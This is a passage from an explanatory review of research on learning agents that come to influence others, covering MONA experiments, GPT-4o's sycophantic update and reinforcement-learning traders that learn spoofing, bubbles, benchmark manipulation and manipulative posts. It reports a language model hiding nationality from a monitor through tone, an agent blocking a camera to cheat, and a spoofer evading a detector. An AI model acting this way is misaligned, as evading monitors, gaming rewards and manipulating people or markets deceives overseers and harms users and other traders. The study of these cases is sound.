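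In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was the setup with ten learners compared after every round, where the agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. No Q-learner cooperated most of the time any more.

Swapping had no significant effect on how far the news site's users changed under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. The copies of the site started with the same users but drifted apart, so the best recommendation in one could be wrong in another. The method also assumes that the copies don't affect one another, which would rarely be true of traders on linked exchanges or readers who share articles. It also needs learners that differ, because a single model serving every copy still benefits from its own influence after a swap.

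### Later tests with a language model

These learners were very small, even by 2020 standards. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of horizons on a large language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their method trains each step only on its own reward, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which passes reward from later steps back to earlier ones.

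In one task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The experimenters built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It wrote that a Welsh applicant had "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but that the same figures left an English applicant with "very little disposable income". Changing only the stated nationality made the model's decisions much less accurate, which showed that they depended on nationality. The model trained one step at a time didn't signal nationality in this way.

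Influence returned when the reward for the rewriting step depended on the outcome. In this version, a second model that had stopped learning read the rewritten application and made the decision that determined the writer's reward. The writer again learned to hint at nationality through tone, and the reader decided accordingly. This is very close to the belief route, because the text changed what the reader took to be true about an applicant, and the writer was rewarded for the reader's response. A one-step horizon did not prevent this, because the reward for that step already depended on the response.

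A short horizon can also keep an agent from doing its job well. In a small grid game that Farquhar and colleagues used, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and score with two. Longer horizons made this cheating more likely. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in Farquhar and colleagues' released results, an ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while a short-horizon agent with perfect guidance never cheated and did the job properly 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect guidance with a program that had learned to judge moves from examples, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the job only 11.9% of the time. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so more training might close much of that gap.

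These experiments confirm that the horizon matters in a large model, but they don't test selection among many learners, so they don't show how strong the effect of selection would be at scale.

### Long horizons outside the training run

Rewarding each action only for its immediate result may still reward influence over beliefs, because a single action can both change what someone believes and earn a reward for doing so. For example, a chatbot's answer can convince a reader who then rates it straight away. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method can't prevent this.

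Developers also choose among finished models, and that choice can depend on effects over a much longer period than the training covered. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes the period over which training pressures a model to do well from the period people would naturally call an episode. A company may think of one conversation as the episode while its choice of model rewards effects that last for weeks.

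An A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different groups of users, can favour a version that influences users' beliefs, even if every version was trained only on immediate clicks. Suppose version A holds each user's attention for 10 minutes a day. Version B holds it for only 9 minutes on the first day, but convinces users that they will miss something if they stay away, and holds it for 12 minutes on each later day. A one-day test favours A. Over two weeks, A collects 140 minutes per user and B collects 165, so the company releases B. The length of the test affects how much later rewards count, as the discount factor does in training.

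Randomly reassigning users between the versions each day would act like context swapping, because both versions would share the benefit of B's influence. But the test could no longer measure whether a version keeps its users, which companies often want to know.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, went through this kind of selection. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests promising models on a small share of users and compares the models by users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many versions of the update and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers of one version,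 known as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too flattering, but OpenAI released it, then withdrew it within days.

Daily return is a reward with a long horizon because it depends on what earlier conversations led users to think and feel. People may also return because a product is useful, which is how OpenAI interprets the figure. OpenAI traced the flattery mainly to training, so the case doesn't show that selection created it. A new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check, and the A/B test then counted in the model's favour.

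Retraining can lengthen the horizon over which a model's effects are rewarded, even without any comparison between versions. For example, a video feed might show equal numbers of cooking and chess videos, where watching cooking makes people want more of it and watching chess does not. After a month, cooking gets more clicks. A new model trained on those clicks will show more cooking, and the next will show more still, although each round of training counted only immediate clicks. As with the Q-learner, the current action gets credit for circumstances that earlier actions created. The starting point matters here too, because if cooking had begun with fewer clicks, the first model might have dropped it before anyone came to want more of it.

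It is uncertain how far selection can push a real system. The unit tests failed most often with large populations and frequent comparisons, and a company choosing among a handful of chatbots applies far less selection pressure. But the pressure adds up if each new version starts from the last winner.

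## Trading algorithms that learn to spoof

Researchers can study learned influence more closely in markets than in chatbots, because an exchange records every order, response and payment. A spoofer distorts the balance between offers to buy and offers to sell.

### Why traders watch the balance of orders

Order-book imbalance measures that balance:

imbalance = (bid volume − ask volume) / (bid volume + ask volume)

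Bid volume usually means the number of shares that traders want to buy at the best bid, and ask volume the number on offer at the best ask, the lowest price any seller will accept. The result lies between −1 and 1. With 600 shares bid for and 400 on offer, it is 0.2. A bid for 1,400 more at the same price raises it to 0.67. Some versions also count orders at less attractive prices, and a false bid just below the best one can distort only these.

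When the queue of bids is longer than the queue of asks, it suggests buying pressure, as *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (2015) explains. Traders have good reason to act on this imbalance, because *Instantaneous order impact and high-frequency strategy optimization in limit order books* (2017) found that it strongly predicts the next two changes in the mid-price, the point halfway between the best bid and the best ask. It predicts almost nothing after those two changes, so traders have to act on it quickly.

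Nasdaq records from April 2023 show that trading closely follows imbalance. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, calls a book buy-heavy when imbalance is above one third, sell-heavy when it is below minus one third, and neutral in between. For Apple shares, market orders (those that trade at once at the best available price) to buy arrived 0.525 times a second when the book was buy-heavy and 0.060 times a second when it was sell-heavy.

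That is almost nine times as many orders, but they averaged 62 shares rather than 146, so the volume bought rose less than fourfold. García Arenas describes the net effect as more buying in a buy-heavy book. However, the thesis's own averages for Microsoft and Tesla imply the opposite. Traders bought about 10 Microsoft shares a second when the book was buy-heavy and 21 when it was sell-heavy.

A spoofer with shares to sell cares most about how soon a sell order will trade. For Apple, a one-share sell order at the back of the queue at the best ask had a 9.3% chance of trading within half a second when the order book was buy-heavy, and a 4.5% chance when it was sell-heavy. For Cisco, the chances were 2.0% and 0.4%.

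### An early model with the manipulation built in

Early work on spoofing and reinforcement learning took other traders' reactions for granted. In *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015), a trader moves around a small grid whose squares stand for levels of portfolio growth. An obstacle on one square represents a shortage of people to trade with. The trader can do nothing, buy or sell honestly, or buy or sell manipulatively, which moves the obstacle out of the way.

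The researchers supplied the grid, the actions and their effects, so the program could calculate the best policy without trial and error. It used value iteration, which repeatedly updates each square's value from those of its neighbours until the values settle. When manipulation cost no more than honest trading, it was among the best actions in most squares, and from one of those squares it reached the target in two moves rather than four.

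The researchers then tried two deterrents. Raising the cost of each manipulative action from 1 to 4.53, to represent a fine, removed manipulation from the best policy. Making the action's effect unreliable worked less well, since spoofing was still optimal in some squares when it moved the obstacle only 10% of the time. In the model, the trader paid the fine for every attempt, but real spoofers often escape detection, so a real fine would have to be larger to deter them equally well.

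### A learner among simulated traders

Byrd replaced the assumed reaction with a population of simulated traders. Five hundred place random orders around a private estimate of the share's value. Another 500 are value traders, who buy when the price is below their private estimate and sell when it is above. The remaining ten are book readers, fast traders who forecast short-term price moves from the order book.

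Byrd first confirmed that the scripted spoofer could make money in this market at the expense of the book readers. Byrd then replaced it with a Q-learning trader, trained the trader for ten simulated days, and measured its results over the next ten. Its messages reached the exchange in 33 billionths of a second, while those of the book readers took at least 21 millionths, so it could withdraw a bid before the book readers could sell to it.

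One version of the learner could only buy at once, sell, or wait. It earned about $405 a day. The other version could also place a large bid slightly below the market, cancel it, or cancel and replace it. It earned $23,644 a day with bids for 750 shares, $120,997 with 1,500, and $61,764 with 2,500. It also had rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks happened when somebody sold to one of the false bids.

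The learner's profit came at the expense of the book readers. With bids of 1,500 shares, nine of them lost an average of $546,697 a day each, and the one nearest the exchange lost $101,012. The learner kept only 2.4% of the total, about $5.02 million. Nearly all the rest went to the random traders and value traders, who gained an average of $7,732 and $2,068 each, respectively, because the book readers were trading at bad prices. The book readers' losses were about 40 times the learner's profit, so a regulator who looked only at that profit would badly underestimate the harm.

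### How much the experiment proves

The best evidence that the profit came through the book readers' beliefs is the effect of order size. The book readers' average losses rose with every increase in the size of the bid, from $118,565 at 750 shares to $756,587 at 2,500, while the traders who ignored the book lost nothing. The learner already held as many shares as it was allowed, so a bigger bid couldn't help it buy more.

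The gap between $405 and $121,000 is weaker evidence than it looks. The restricted trader couldn't leave bids in the book, so it also couldn't use them honestly, to buy more cheaply by waiting for a seller. A fairer comparison would give the learner every action but hide its bids from the book readers.

The learner also had little to search through, because it had at most seven yes-or-no facts, which make 128 possible situations, and six actions. Byrd had already checked that a handwritten policy using the same facts and actions could spoof at a profit, though nobody pushed the learner towards that policy.

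The dollar amounts are a poor guide to real markets, because the book readers keep using the same forecasting rule while losing half a million dollars a day. A real firm would have switched the program off on the first day.

Byrd also measured spoofing directly, using a neural network to recognise it. The network takes a trader's last 20 messages to the exchange and produces a score from 0 to 1. Byrd trained it on message sequences from the simulated market, about 3% of which came from scripted spoofers. It made 37 errors on roughly 520,000 sequences it had not seen before. The unrestricted learner's messages scored 0.755 on average, and the restricted learner's scored practically zero.

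The recogniser needed only each message's type (order or cancellation) and side (buy or sell). Adding price and size did not improve it. A high score therefore means that a trader's orders and cancellations follow the same pattern as the script's, but does not show that they misled anyone. The task would probably also be harder on a real exchange, where honest traders cancel constantly. In García Arenas's data, traders placed about 7.0 new bids a second for Apple when the book was neutral, and cancelled 6.0.

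### Training with a spoofing recogniser

Byrd then used the recogniser to discourage spoofing during training, in two ways. Reward shaping reduces the reward for a profitable sale when the preceding messages look like spoofing:

r′ = r × (1 − z)

Here r is the original reward and z is the recogniser's score. A sale that made $100 after a sequence scoring 0.9 counts as $10.

Action reranking leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses. Before each choice, the recogniser scores the sequence that every available action would produce. The probability of choosing action a in situation s is then

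P(a | s) = exp[Q(s, a)(1 − z_a)] / Σ_j exp[Q(s, j)(1 − z_j)]

where Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of future reward, z_a is the score if it takes action a, and the sum runs over all the actions j. Suppose the agent can either place another bid, with an estimate of 3, or sell, with an estimate of 1. It would normally place the bid 88% of the time. If the bid would score 0.9 and the sale 0, that falls to 33%. The formula backfires when an estimate is negative, because a score of 0.9 turns −3 into −0.3 and makes the suspicious action more likely.

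The table gives daily averages. All the traders that could place bids used 2,500 shares, and the losses exclude the book reader nearest the exchange.

| Learning trader | Profit | Recogniser's score | Loss per book reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Unrestricted | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| With reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| With action reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

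Byrd concludes that the guided traders made good profits without learning to spoof. They did far less damage than the unrestricted trader, and the very large losses disappeared. But each book reader still lost nearly 50 times as much to them as to the restricted trader. The guided traders may have placed large bids they were willing to have filled, and misled the book readers by accident. Or they may have found a form of spoofing that the recogniser missed. The recogniser's low scores can't show which explanation is right, because training had pushed those scores down. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only prevent spoofing that the recogniser detects.

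Evasion is a realistic worry. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes an order-placing model that learned to disguise its spoofing as legitimate market making. It concludes from this model, Byrd's experiment and a few other studies that spoofing by such agents "arises often". These studies show that spoofing can arise, but not how often it would arise elsewhere, because researchers built the markets in them to study spoofing.

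### When spoofing is the best policy

*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, a November 2023 working paper by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, introduced a model of when the best policy for an ordinary market maker would include spoofing. The model uses probabilities estimated from Nasdaq records, and its latest version is in García Arenas's thesis.

The market maker earns money by buying at the bid and selling at the ask, but dislikes holding shares, or owing them, because their price may move. At each step, it knows its inventory and whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. It can place a small or large order to buy or sell at the best price, trade at once with a market order, or do nothing. It withdraws any large order before the next step, and at most one unit of it can trade. The reward at each step is

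change in wealth − λ × (inventory)²

where λ measures aversion to holding inventory.

García Arenas classes sequences of the actions on this list as manipulative, rather than any single action. A sequence counts if the market maker has shares to sell, places a large bid that makes the book buy-heavy, and then places an order to sell (or the reverse, if it needs to buy). In the model, a large bid has the same chance of trading as a small one and earns the same immediate reward. They differ only in their effect on the book, which a large bid makes buy-heavy at the next step with probability 1 − κ. When the best policy chooses the large bid over the small one, the only reason is how other traders will respond, which is dependence in the sense defined earlier.

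Suppose a market maker in Apple stock acts every half second and has one share to sell in a sell-heavy book. A sell order has a 4.5% chance of trading. If the market maker first displays a large bid, and the bid always tilts the book (κ = 0), a sell order at the next step has a 9.3% chance. But the bid itself has an 11.2% chance of trading, which would leave the market maker with two shares.

How much this matters depends on λ. If λ is practically zero, the market maker can alternate between large bids in a sell-heavy book and large offers in a buy-heavy one, and will trade in about 10.2% of steps. If it placed only small orders, always on the more promising side, it would trade in about 8.9%. Manipulation therefore brings about 16% more trades in this idealised case, a useful gain but much smaller than the one in Byrd's market.

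García Arenas proves that the best policy manipulates for some range of λ if the market meets certain conditions:

- Orders to sell trade more readily than orders to buy when the book is buy-heavy, and less readily when it is sell-heavy.
- The chance of selling in a buy-heavy book is close to the chance of buying in a sell-heavy one. This condition mainly simplifies the proof.
- A large order makes the book tilt its way more often than it otherwise would.

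The records cover six stocks, each at intervals of half a second, one second and five seconds. The condition on selling and buying held in all 18 cases, and the condition on similar chances failed only for Microsoft at half a second. For the proof to apply, a large order must tilt the book at least 50% to 80% of the time for most of the stocks, and at least 80% to 96% of the time for Cisco and Intel, whose books rarely swing from one side to the other. Manipulation disappears from the best policy when λ is high enough, because a false order that gets filled then costs too much. It also disappears as the gap between bid and ask shrinks towards zero, because the market maker can then use market orders at almost no cost.

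The large bid looks the same to its victims in both cases, but it serves two purposes. At low values of λ, the market maker is better off if the false bid trades, because it then earns half the gap between bid and ask and can sell quickly in the tilted book. At higher values, it is better off if the bid doesn't trade, because its only aim is to sell what it already holds. Cartea and colleagues called both uses spoofing in 2023, but the thesis reserves that word for the second and calls the first "manipulation for a round-trip trade".

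### From the best policy to a learned one

The theorem assumes that the algorithm finds the best policy. García Arenas computes that policy from known probabilities, so the result shows what a successful learner would do, but not whether a program could learn this from experience. A program would need many attempts to notice that a false bid raises the chance of a sale from 4.5% to 9.3%.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tests how noise affects this kind of learning. Its simulated trader manipulates the price through real purchases and sales. Each trade moves the price permanently, but a large trade moves it only slightly more than a small one, so ten purchases of one share raise the price about eight times as much as one purchase of ten. A trader can exploit this by buying and selling at different speeds, if the extra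 cost of large trades is low enough.

The learner didn't know this rule, but at moderate volatility it found profitable sequences, even from fairly little data. It also did better there than a rival method that knew the form of the rule but had to estimate its parameters. At low volatility the rival did better, because its estimates were accurate. At high volatility neither method found a way to profit, which suggests that random price movements offer some protection against manipulation. The price in this market follows a formula, with no observers whose beliefs could change, so the experiment is better evidence about whether a program can learn manipulation than about why manipulation works.

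### Would a planted order have the same effect?

García Arenas assumed a value for κ rather than measuring it. The thesis estimates the chances of trading by placing imaginary one-share orders at the back of the real queues and following them through the records. This is a form of market replay, so nobody in the data reacted to a false order. The estimates show what usually follows a buy-heavy book, but what follows may differ when a spoofer has made the book buy-heavy.

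Suppose traders are bidding for 600 shares and offering 600. Imbalance rises to 0.5 if buyers take 400 of the shares on offer, or if a spoofer adds a bid for 1,200. A new sell order waits behind 200 shares in the first case and 600 in the second. Some of the faster selling in the Nasdaq records must come from shorter queues of sell orders, which a false bid doesn't create.

Real imbalance also has causes that a planted order lacks. *Limit Order Strategic Placement with Adverse Selection Risk* (2016) argues that imbalance contains information about investors' large orders, which they carry out in pieces. If a pension fund is halfway through buying a million shares, its remaining orders will push the price up even if no one is watching the order book, whereas a spoofer's bid has no such buyer behind it.

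Traders may not use imbalance to forecast prices. *Optimal liquidity-based trading tactics* (2018) examined a week of order-book records from September 2014 and found that traders use market orders when imbalance strongly favours their side. It interprets this as a rush to buy shares before they run out. A false bid doesn't change the number of shares on offer, so a trader who looked only at that number would ignore it. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) conjectures that some traders do buy because imbalance leads them to expect a price rise.

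*Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) describes a simulator that generates orders one after another, based on features of the book such as imbalance. Holding imbalance at a high value made the simulator produce a larger share of market orders to buy, and the price rose. This intervention shows that imbalance drives prices inside the simulator. But the simulator learned its responses from patterns in data, so it could treat a planted bid like one from a real buyer.

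There is better evidence that planted orders affect real traders. García Arenas cites a survey by the Dutch financial regulator in which trading firms reported that their algorithms use between 100 and 1,000 inputs, and that imbalance is one of the most important. The thesis also cites research on the Korea Exchange that used data identifying individual traders and found that spoofers made substantial extra profits, which they could hardly have done if nobody had reacted to their orders. But spoofers presumably choose the stocks and moments where spoofing works best, so we can't infer the effect of an average false order from their profits. The direction of García Arenas's result is therefore believable, but we still don't know whether a false order tilts the book often enough in any particular stock.

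### Two market makers learning together

García Arenas also put two market makers in the same simulated market, one ten times as averse to holding inventory as the other. A large order from either tilts the order book, and large orders on opposite sides cancel out. In one version, each used the policy that would be best if it were the only market maker. In the other, both started from those policies and kept learning together through Q-learning.

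Learning together changed which market makers manipulated. With Cisco shares, half-second steps and four units each to sell, the separately trained market makers completed an average of 9.4 and 8.7 manipulative sequences in 50 steps. After they learned together, the more averse one completed none and the other completed an average of 14.9. García Arenas describes this as coordination, in which one market maker benefits from the other's large orders and avoids cancelling them out. Neither could see the other's inventory, and they could communicate only through the order book.

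After learning together, the two market makers completed fewer manipulative sequences in total than when each followed its own separately trained policy, although the word "coordination" may suggest they did more harm. This held in all 54 cases the thesis reports, which cover six stocks, three intervals and three combinations of starting inventory. Both already had manipulative policies when they began learning together, so the experiment doesn't show two learners discovering the practice from scratch.

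### Liquidity as a defence

A market is liquid when traders can buy or sell a lot quickly and cheaply. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues tested whether liquidity makes spoofing harder. Their simulated market has 12 traders who ignore the order book, 12 who learn from it, a market maker and a spoofer. They created nine levels of liquidity by changing how closely the market maker's orders cluster around the asset's estimated value.

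The spoofer always displays a bid for 200 units just below the best bid and an order to sell one unit. Reinforcement learning sets only the price of the sell order, so the spoofer learns how to profit from a deception that the researchers supplied. Gu and colleagues compared it with a spoofer whose selling price they tuned by search, and with a simple one that always sells one price step above the estimated value.

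The tuned spoofer's best selling price was 10 steps above the estimated value in the most liquid market and 140 in the least liquid. In liquid markets it made many sales at a small profit, much as an honest trader might. In illiquid markets it made fewer sales but earned far more on each, and the traders who learn from the order book lost much more. Those traders were often better off with the simple spoofer than without it, because it sold to them so cheaply.

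The market maker protects these traders by giving them better evidence. A trader who wants to buy estimates the chance that a bid at price p will succeed as

(T + A) / (T + A + R)

where T counts recent successful bids at p or below, A counts offers to sell at p or below, and R counts failed bids at p or above. Suppose T + A is 4 and R is 1, which gives 80%. If a large false bid adds 20 to R, the estimate drops to 16%, and the trader bids higher. If the market maker then adds eight offers at p or below, the estimate recovers to 36%. Those offers also compete with the spoofer's own sale, because buyers take the cheapest offer first.

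Speed matters more in liquid markets, where the spoofer relies on making many sales. In the most liquid market, a spoofer that returned every 50 time steps on average earned 34.5% more than one that returned about every 167, but in the least liquid market it earned only 12.6% more. Slower spoofers also had more of their false bids filled.

Gu and colleagues suggest that keeping markets liquid could be a natural defence against spoofing. This defence would work only if the market maker's orders are genuine, but in García Arenas's model the market maker places the false orders.

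## Price bubbles, benchmarks and social media posts

A spoofer misleads other traders with orders it intends to cancel, but genuine trades can mislead them too. If a trader buys enough to raise the price, others may expect the price to keep rising and buy as well. The trader can then sell at the higher price. Manipulators often add false claims about the company, in a scheme known as pump and dump.

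### Inflating a price together

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026) studies whether several learning programs can do this as a group. The simulated market contains positive-feedback investors, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. It also contains arbitrageurs, who trade against prices that are too high or too low but lack the means to correct them fully. The learners are a few informed speculators, each large enough to move the price.

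A made-up example shows how such speculators could profit. Suppose a share is worth $100, and its price moves by $1 for every 1,000 shares that traders buy or sell on balance. Each order trades at the average of the prices before and after it. Two speculators buy 1,000 shares each at an average of $101, which raises the price to $102. Feedback investors then buy 1,500 shares for every dollar of the rise, or 3,000 in all. The arbitrageurs can afford to sell only 1,000, so the price reaches $104. The speculators then sell together at an average of $103, and each makes $2,000.

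The profit depends on the other participants. If the feedback investors bought only 250 shares for each dollar the price rose, the arbitrageurs would outweigh them and each speculator would lose $500. In the original example, a speculator acting alone would make $500, a quarter of what each makes with a partner.

Dou identifies two obstacles to such a partnership. The first is time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that suits everyone at the start no longer does once the price is high. A speculator makes $2,500 by selling just before its partner, leaving the partner $1,500, so each has a reason to sell first. The second is weak punishment. If a speculator doesn't join the buying, no large bubble forms, and the others then have little means of punishing it.

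The learners in Dou's simulations overcame both obstacles without communicating. They could all see the price, and they responded to it using what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's 2026 paper for the European Central Bank, explains the simpler kind of price trigger. Each learner holds back because it has learned that doing otherwise will push the price past some threshold, after which the others will trade aggressively and reduce its profits. The rules that sustain a bubble are similar but more complex.

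They also needed more than ordinary Q-learning, which Goldstein calls reactive because it adjusts to outcomes that have already happened. The bubble experiments used "AI planning", or coupled Q-learning, which gives the program some structure for anticipating how its actions will change the conditions it faces later. In the example above, a reactive learner would have to repeat the whole cycle many times, with a partner that was also experimenting, before it came to treat its purchases as worthwhile. A planner, however, can value a purchase partly by the demand it is likely to create.

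In the price path Goldstein describes, the asset's true value rises first. The planning speculators then buy together, push the price well above the new value, and sell until it returns to that value. Reactive learners did not do this. Speculators can also reverse the strategy by driving a price too low and then buying back. Dou reports that the learners settled on such strategies when feedback trading was strong and made the market considerably more fragile.

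The feedback investors are fixed observers, like the book readers in Byrd's spoofing experiment. Their purchases show that they expect the price to keep rising, but they needn't be wrong about what the asset is worth. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) examined the written reasoning of language models trading an asset with a true value of 14. When the price rose above that, the models often wrote that it was too high but bought anyway, betting that they could sell before it fell. Speculators could exploit such buyers' mistaken beliefs about when others will sell.

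A single agent can also manipulate followers. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite Mizuta (2020), in which a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly varies and selects strategies, found a pump-and-dump pattern in an artificial market with trend followers.

### Real algorithms in a modelled market

Goldstein argues that external validity, the extent to which a result holds outside the experiment, is much less of a worry with AI subjects than with human ones. People may behave differently in a laboratory than at work, but algorithms "do not know the difference between the two". The paper calls the simulation results "quite credible" as a guide to AI's effect on real markets. In the accompanying slides, Goldstein (2026) is more cautious and says only that experiments on AI are less subject to the concern.

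The argument holds for the algorithm, because a table of Q-values responds to the states and rewards it receives, wherever they come from, whereas a language model might recognise an experiment from its description. But the algorithm is the only part of the market that the experimenters can carry over unchanged. They wrote the rules for how feedback investors and arbitrageurs behave and how orders move prices. In the made-up example, a weaker reaction from feedback investors turned the profit into a loss.

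Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) give an example of this dependence in *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*. They put one institutional trader in a market with 20,000 retail traders who follow the herd. An evolutionary search found a strategy that let the institutional trader exploit the others over repeated cycles. But as the title states, the cycles require square-root price impact, under which an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far.

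Behavior also depends on the choice of algorithm. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues compared Q-learning investors with language models in a simulation where investors decide whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. The Q-learners coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. The language models recognized the structure of the problem but differed in their beliefs about it, so they coordinated less well and were harder to predict. A firm that trades with a language model may therefore behave very differently from the speculators in Dou's market, even under the same conditions.

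The number of learners also matters. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) found that AI traders learned roughly the same kind of strategy as the best possible policy, but earned less profit than that policy when many of them interacted. Each trader's experiments added noise to prices, which made it harder for the others to learn. A few speculators may therefore find a joint strategy that a larger group would not.

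The same algorithm can produce different results in the same simulated market as conditions change. Goldstein reports related experiments on collusion, a different phenomenon in which speculators keep profits high by competing less. The learners colluded when the market had little noise or a lot of it, but not in between. To predict whether they would collude in a real market, a researcher would need to know how noisy that market was.

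The most important omission is probably that the feedback investors never learn. Real investors might notice that they keep buying near the top, and some would stop. Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) have since taken up part of this problem in *The Limits of AI Trading*. They say that a proper comparison of AI and human traders requires humans who anticipate the AI's behaviour and respond to it. Their model includes such humans but removes the AI's market power to isolate how well it trades, so it can't show whether a bubble would survive if investors anticipated it.

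The bubble experiments establish that planning learners can solve a difficult coordination problem using only prices. Whether they would have the opportunity in real markets depends mainly on how many investors chase prices, and how persistently. Goldstein acknowledges that data from real markets can't yet help much, because researchers can't see which traders use which algorithms.

### Trading to move a benchmark

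A trader can also profit from a distorted price without selling anything at that price. Many contracts pay according to a financial benchmark, a published figure for a market's value or rate. Some benchmarks are averages of the prices of actual trades, so anyone who trades can affect them.

Suppose a contract pays its holder $1 million for every dollar by which the benchmark rises. The holder buys shares while the benchmark is being calculated and pushes it up by 2 cents, so the contract pays an extra $20,000. If the share purchases lose $3,000, the holder still gains $17,000. The other party to the contract loses the $20,000 and may have had no part in the trading.

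In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) simulated this situation with one manipulator and many background traders. The value of the manipulator's outside holdings depended on the benchmark, while the background traders had no stake in it. The manipulator used either simple handwritten strategies or strategies found by deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network instead of the table used in Q-learning. The background traders used zero-intelligence strategies, which set prices partly at random without reasoning about what other traders are doing.

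Manipulation reduced both the manipulator's own gains from trading and the combined gains of everyone in the market. But the manipulator's outside holdings rose in value by more than enough to offset both reductions, so the traders as a group came out ahead overall. As Shearer and Rauterberg recognise, that total is misleading because it leaves out anyone holding the opposite position in the benchmark. Under natural assumptions, those people pay for the manipulator's gain.

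This is strong evidence that the manipulator's behaviour depended on its stake in the benchmark, since a trader without one would have no reason to accept worse results in the market, as it did. But the manipulator did not gain by changing what others believed. The background traders drew no conclusions from its orders, and a formula turned their prices into a payment. People trust a benchmark to reflect the market fairly when they sign a contract based on it, but after that the contract pays out whether or not anyone still believes the figure.

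### A learner against a fitted model

Belief also plays no part in the market that Tsaknaki and colleagues simulated. A formula determines how far each trade moves the price, and a small trade moves it almost as much as a large one. Buying slowly and selling quickly therefore leaves the price higher than it was at the start.

The trader has 21 steps and must end with no shares. If it is limited to one buying speed and one selling speed, their formula shows that the best plan at their chosen settings is to buy 0.18 units at each of the first 18 steps and sell 1.1 at each of the last three. The purchases raise the price about five times as much as the sales lower it. Plans with more than two speeds can earn more, but the problem has many local solutions, so they ran a numerical search from 500 random starting points to find a good one.

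That search used the true formula. The learner had only a limited amount of simulated data, yet at moderate volatility it beat the rival method, which fitted the formula's parameters to the same amount of data. A small error in the fit can lead to a plan that doesn't suit the real market. The rival method was also given the correct form of the formula, which no real trader would know, so the learner's advantage might be larger in practice. But the learner too would need a market that kept reacting in the same way while it learned.

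### Posts written for profit

Prices and orders convey information to other traders indirectly. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) studies a trading program that could also communicate through social media posts. About every 30 seconds, the program chose how many shares to buy or sell and a number from −1 to 1 for the tone of a post. The simulation turned the number into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and passed it, with a list of recent orders, to Meta's small language model Llama 3.2, which wrote the post.

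Training rewarded the program only for increasing the value of its portfolio. Unlike models trained to persuade, the language model itself did not learn from the profits, so the program controlled the mood of each post but not its content, which was sometimes strange. One very enthusiastic post about Apple presented a string of sell orders as a sign of investors' confidence. Another accused unnamed traders of pump and dump and described a sale of 10,000 shares that never happened.

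The observer was a second program, which traded about once a minute based on the mood of the posts it read. A language classifier labelled each post positive, neutral or negative and gave a confidence score, and the trader acted on the label with the highest total score. Suppose it has read two positive posts, scored 0.9 and 0.6, and one negative post, scored 0.95. The positive total is 1.5 and the negative total is 0.95, so the trader predicts that the price will rise. Another negative post, scored 0.8, would raise the negative total to 1.75, and the trader would then predict a fall.

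Byrd ran the two programs together on recorded Nasdaq orders for eight companies and one fund, first with the learner posting nothing and then with its posts in the reader's feed. The table gives the average profit in dollars, along with the learner's results when it traded without the reader.

| | Learner alone | Learner, silent | Learner, posting | Reader, learner silent | Reader, learner posting |
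|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 385 | 570 | 893 | −15 | −14 |
| AMD | 837 | 437 | 1,200 | −43 | −50 |
| Amazon | 763 | 773 | 1,086 | −20 | −78 |
| Google | 506 | 742 | 299 | −57 | −67 |
| Intel | 18 | 95 | 117 | −17 | −20 |
| Nvidia | 1,040 | 751 | 1,273 | 3 | 19 |
| Palantir | 137 | 33 | −15 | −44 | −36 |
| S&P 500 fund | 814 | 568 | 1,032 | −64 | −42 |
| Tesla | 164 | 826 | 1,344 | 101 | 109 |
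| Average | 518 | 533 | 803 | −17 | −20 |

Posting raised the learner's average profit by about 50%, with gains in seven of the nine cases, and increased the reader's average loss by 14%. Byrd concludes that the learner had found out how to steer the reader's trades to its own advantage.

The evidence for this is weak because the results varied so much between runs. Each stock's average comes from 20 runs, four on each of five days. For Apple, the silent learner's results ranged from a loss of $2,723 to a profit of $2,635. The overall gain was $270. If all the runs were independent, its standard error (how far chance alone would typically move it) would be about $197, making the gain 1.4 standard errors. A difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise about one time in six even if the posts had no effect.

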